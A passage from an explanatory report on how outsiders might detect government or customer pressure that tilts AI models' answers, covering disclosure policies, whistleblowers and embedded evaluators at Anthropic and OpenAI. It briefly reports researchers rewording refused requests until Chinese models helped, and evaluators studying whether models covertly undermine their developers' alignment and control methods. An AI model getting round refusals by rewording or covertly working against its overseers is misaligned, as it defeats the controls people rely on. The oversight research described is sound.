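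The same researchers used a program to reword refused requests while keeping their purpose. On a separate set of requests about authoritarian acts, the Chinese models eventually helped with 74.5% of those they had first refused in English. This preliminary result shows that models can often help with requests they refuse. Some of these requests should be refused, so the result doesn't show whether a refusal was right.

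### What companies publish and what staff can reveal

Tests of behaviour can find a tilt, but they seldom show who wanted it. Documents can sometimes fill this gap.

A developer's published training principles show what it says it intended. If they say a model should treat politicians equally, for example, an auditor can test whether it does. The Oversight Board notes that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and OpenAI all tell their users not to break local laws. If the companies had also trained their models to apply every country's laws to every user, the models could share a tilt towards governments with strict laws. The Board does not claim they did, but its report shows how an outsider could use public documents to find a possible common cause of a tilt.

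Principles won't reveal a private request from an official. The Board therefore recommends that AI companies:

- disclose and explain how they respond to government requests that affect a model's answers, from training until after release
- publish a policy for demands that conflict with international human rights law
- tell users when a law, company policy, government request or informal pressure has influenced an answer, and name the country and the restriction
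- look for restrictive laws that a model has learned unintentionally, and correct the effects

Social media companies already do some of this. Meta, Google and X publish some information about government requests to remove posts. In 2024, Meta began telling users when it had removed a post at a government's request.

Requests about models are harder to report usefully than requests to remove a single post, because a change in training can affect millions of answers and the company may not know which ones. Companies can also disclose only the requests they received. In the invented country, honest reports would reveal the government's part in the +2, unless the law forbade companies to publish them. They would not reveal the +1 from state media, or a change that a company made because it guessed what officials wanted.

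A whistleblower could reveal a request that a company had hidden, and internal messages might show that rivals had received the same one. But whistleblowing depends on someone who knows about the pressure and is willing to take the risk, so it can't reveal a tilt that no one has noticed.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic gave company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as its risk assessment teams have to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six METR employees, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to "close the gap" between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems.

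In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the work of each. None of the published tasks is to look for pressure from a government or a customer, but some of the assessors could come across it:

| Assessor | Company | Main task | What it might see of outside pressure |
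|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Internal discussions and decisions, if staff mention the pressure |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions | Changes to training data or rewards, for the models it examines |
| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run | A change made during that run |
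| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | That the tests do not cover political tilt |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Internal activity during training | An unexplained shift in the model, but not who asked for it |

METR's access at Anthropic is the broadest. Anthropic cannot veto its findings and can require only narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. But NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the model. The first two limits could matter a great deal here, because a government agency's instructions for its own version of Claude might count as customer data. And if a state's attorney general sent Anthropic a threatening letter, much of the company's discussion of how to respond would probably go through its lawyers.

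OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the methods developers use to align and control them. A tilt that OpenAI had added on purpose to please a customer would not count, because the model would be doing what its developer wanted. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

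Pressure on a company is likely to show up in what its staff say to each other, and this is what assessors have the least access to at OpenAI. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest others. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

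Suppose an OpenAI employee told Apollo that an official had asked for friendlier answers. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but perhaps not that it concerned a government.

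Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who assesses them, which worries some experts. The AI business of the consultancy Accenture will evaluate Claude, and Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges in its announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

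METR is the only organisation with staff in both companies, so it has the best chance of noticing the same unexplained change in two rivals' models. It could combine what it learned from each only if its agreements with them allowed it.

Most other developers have no comparable assessors. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the same White House agreement on independent evaluation as Anthropic and OpenAI, but have not announced similar arrangements. Google and Meta did give METR access to their most capable internal models for an earlier exercise, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. That exercise assessed the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, but not the risk of outsiders influencing the models' answers.

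None of the agreement's six signatories is a Chinese developer. Chinese regulators can inspect companies, but they work for the government that requires the tilt. An independent assessor in China would need permission to report on the government's instructions.
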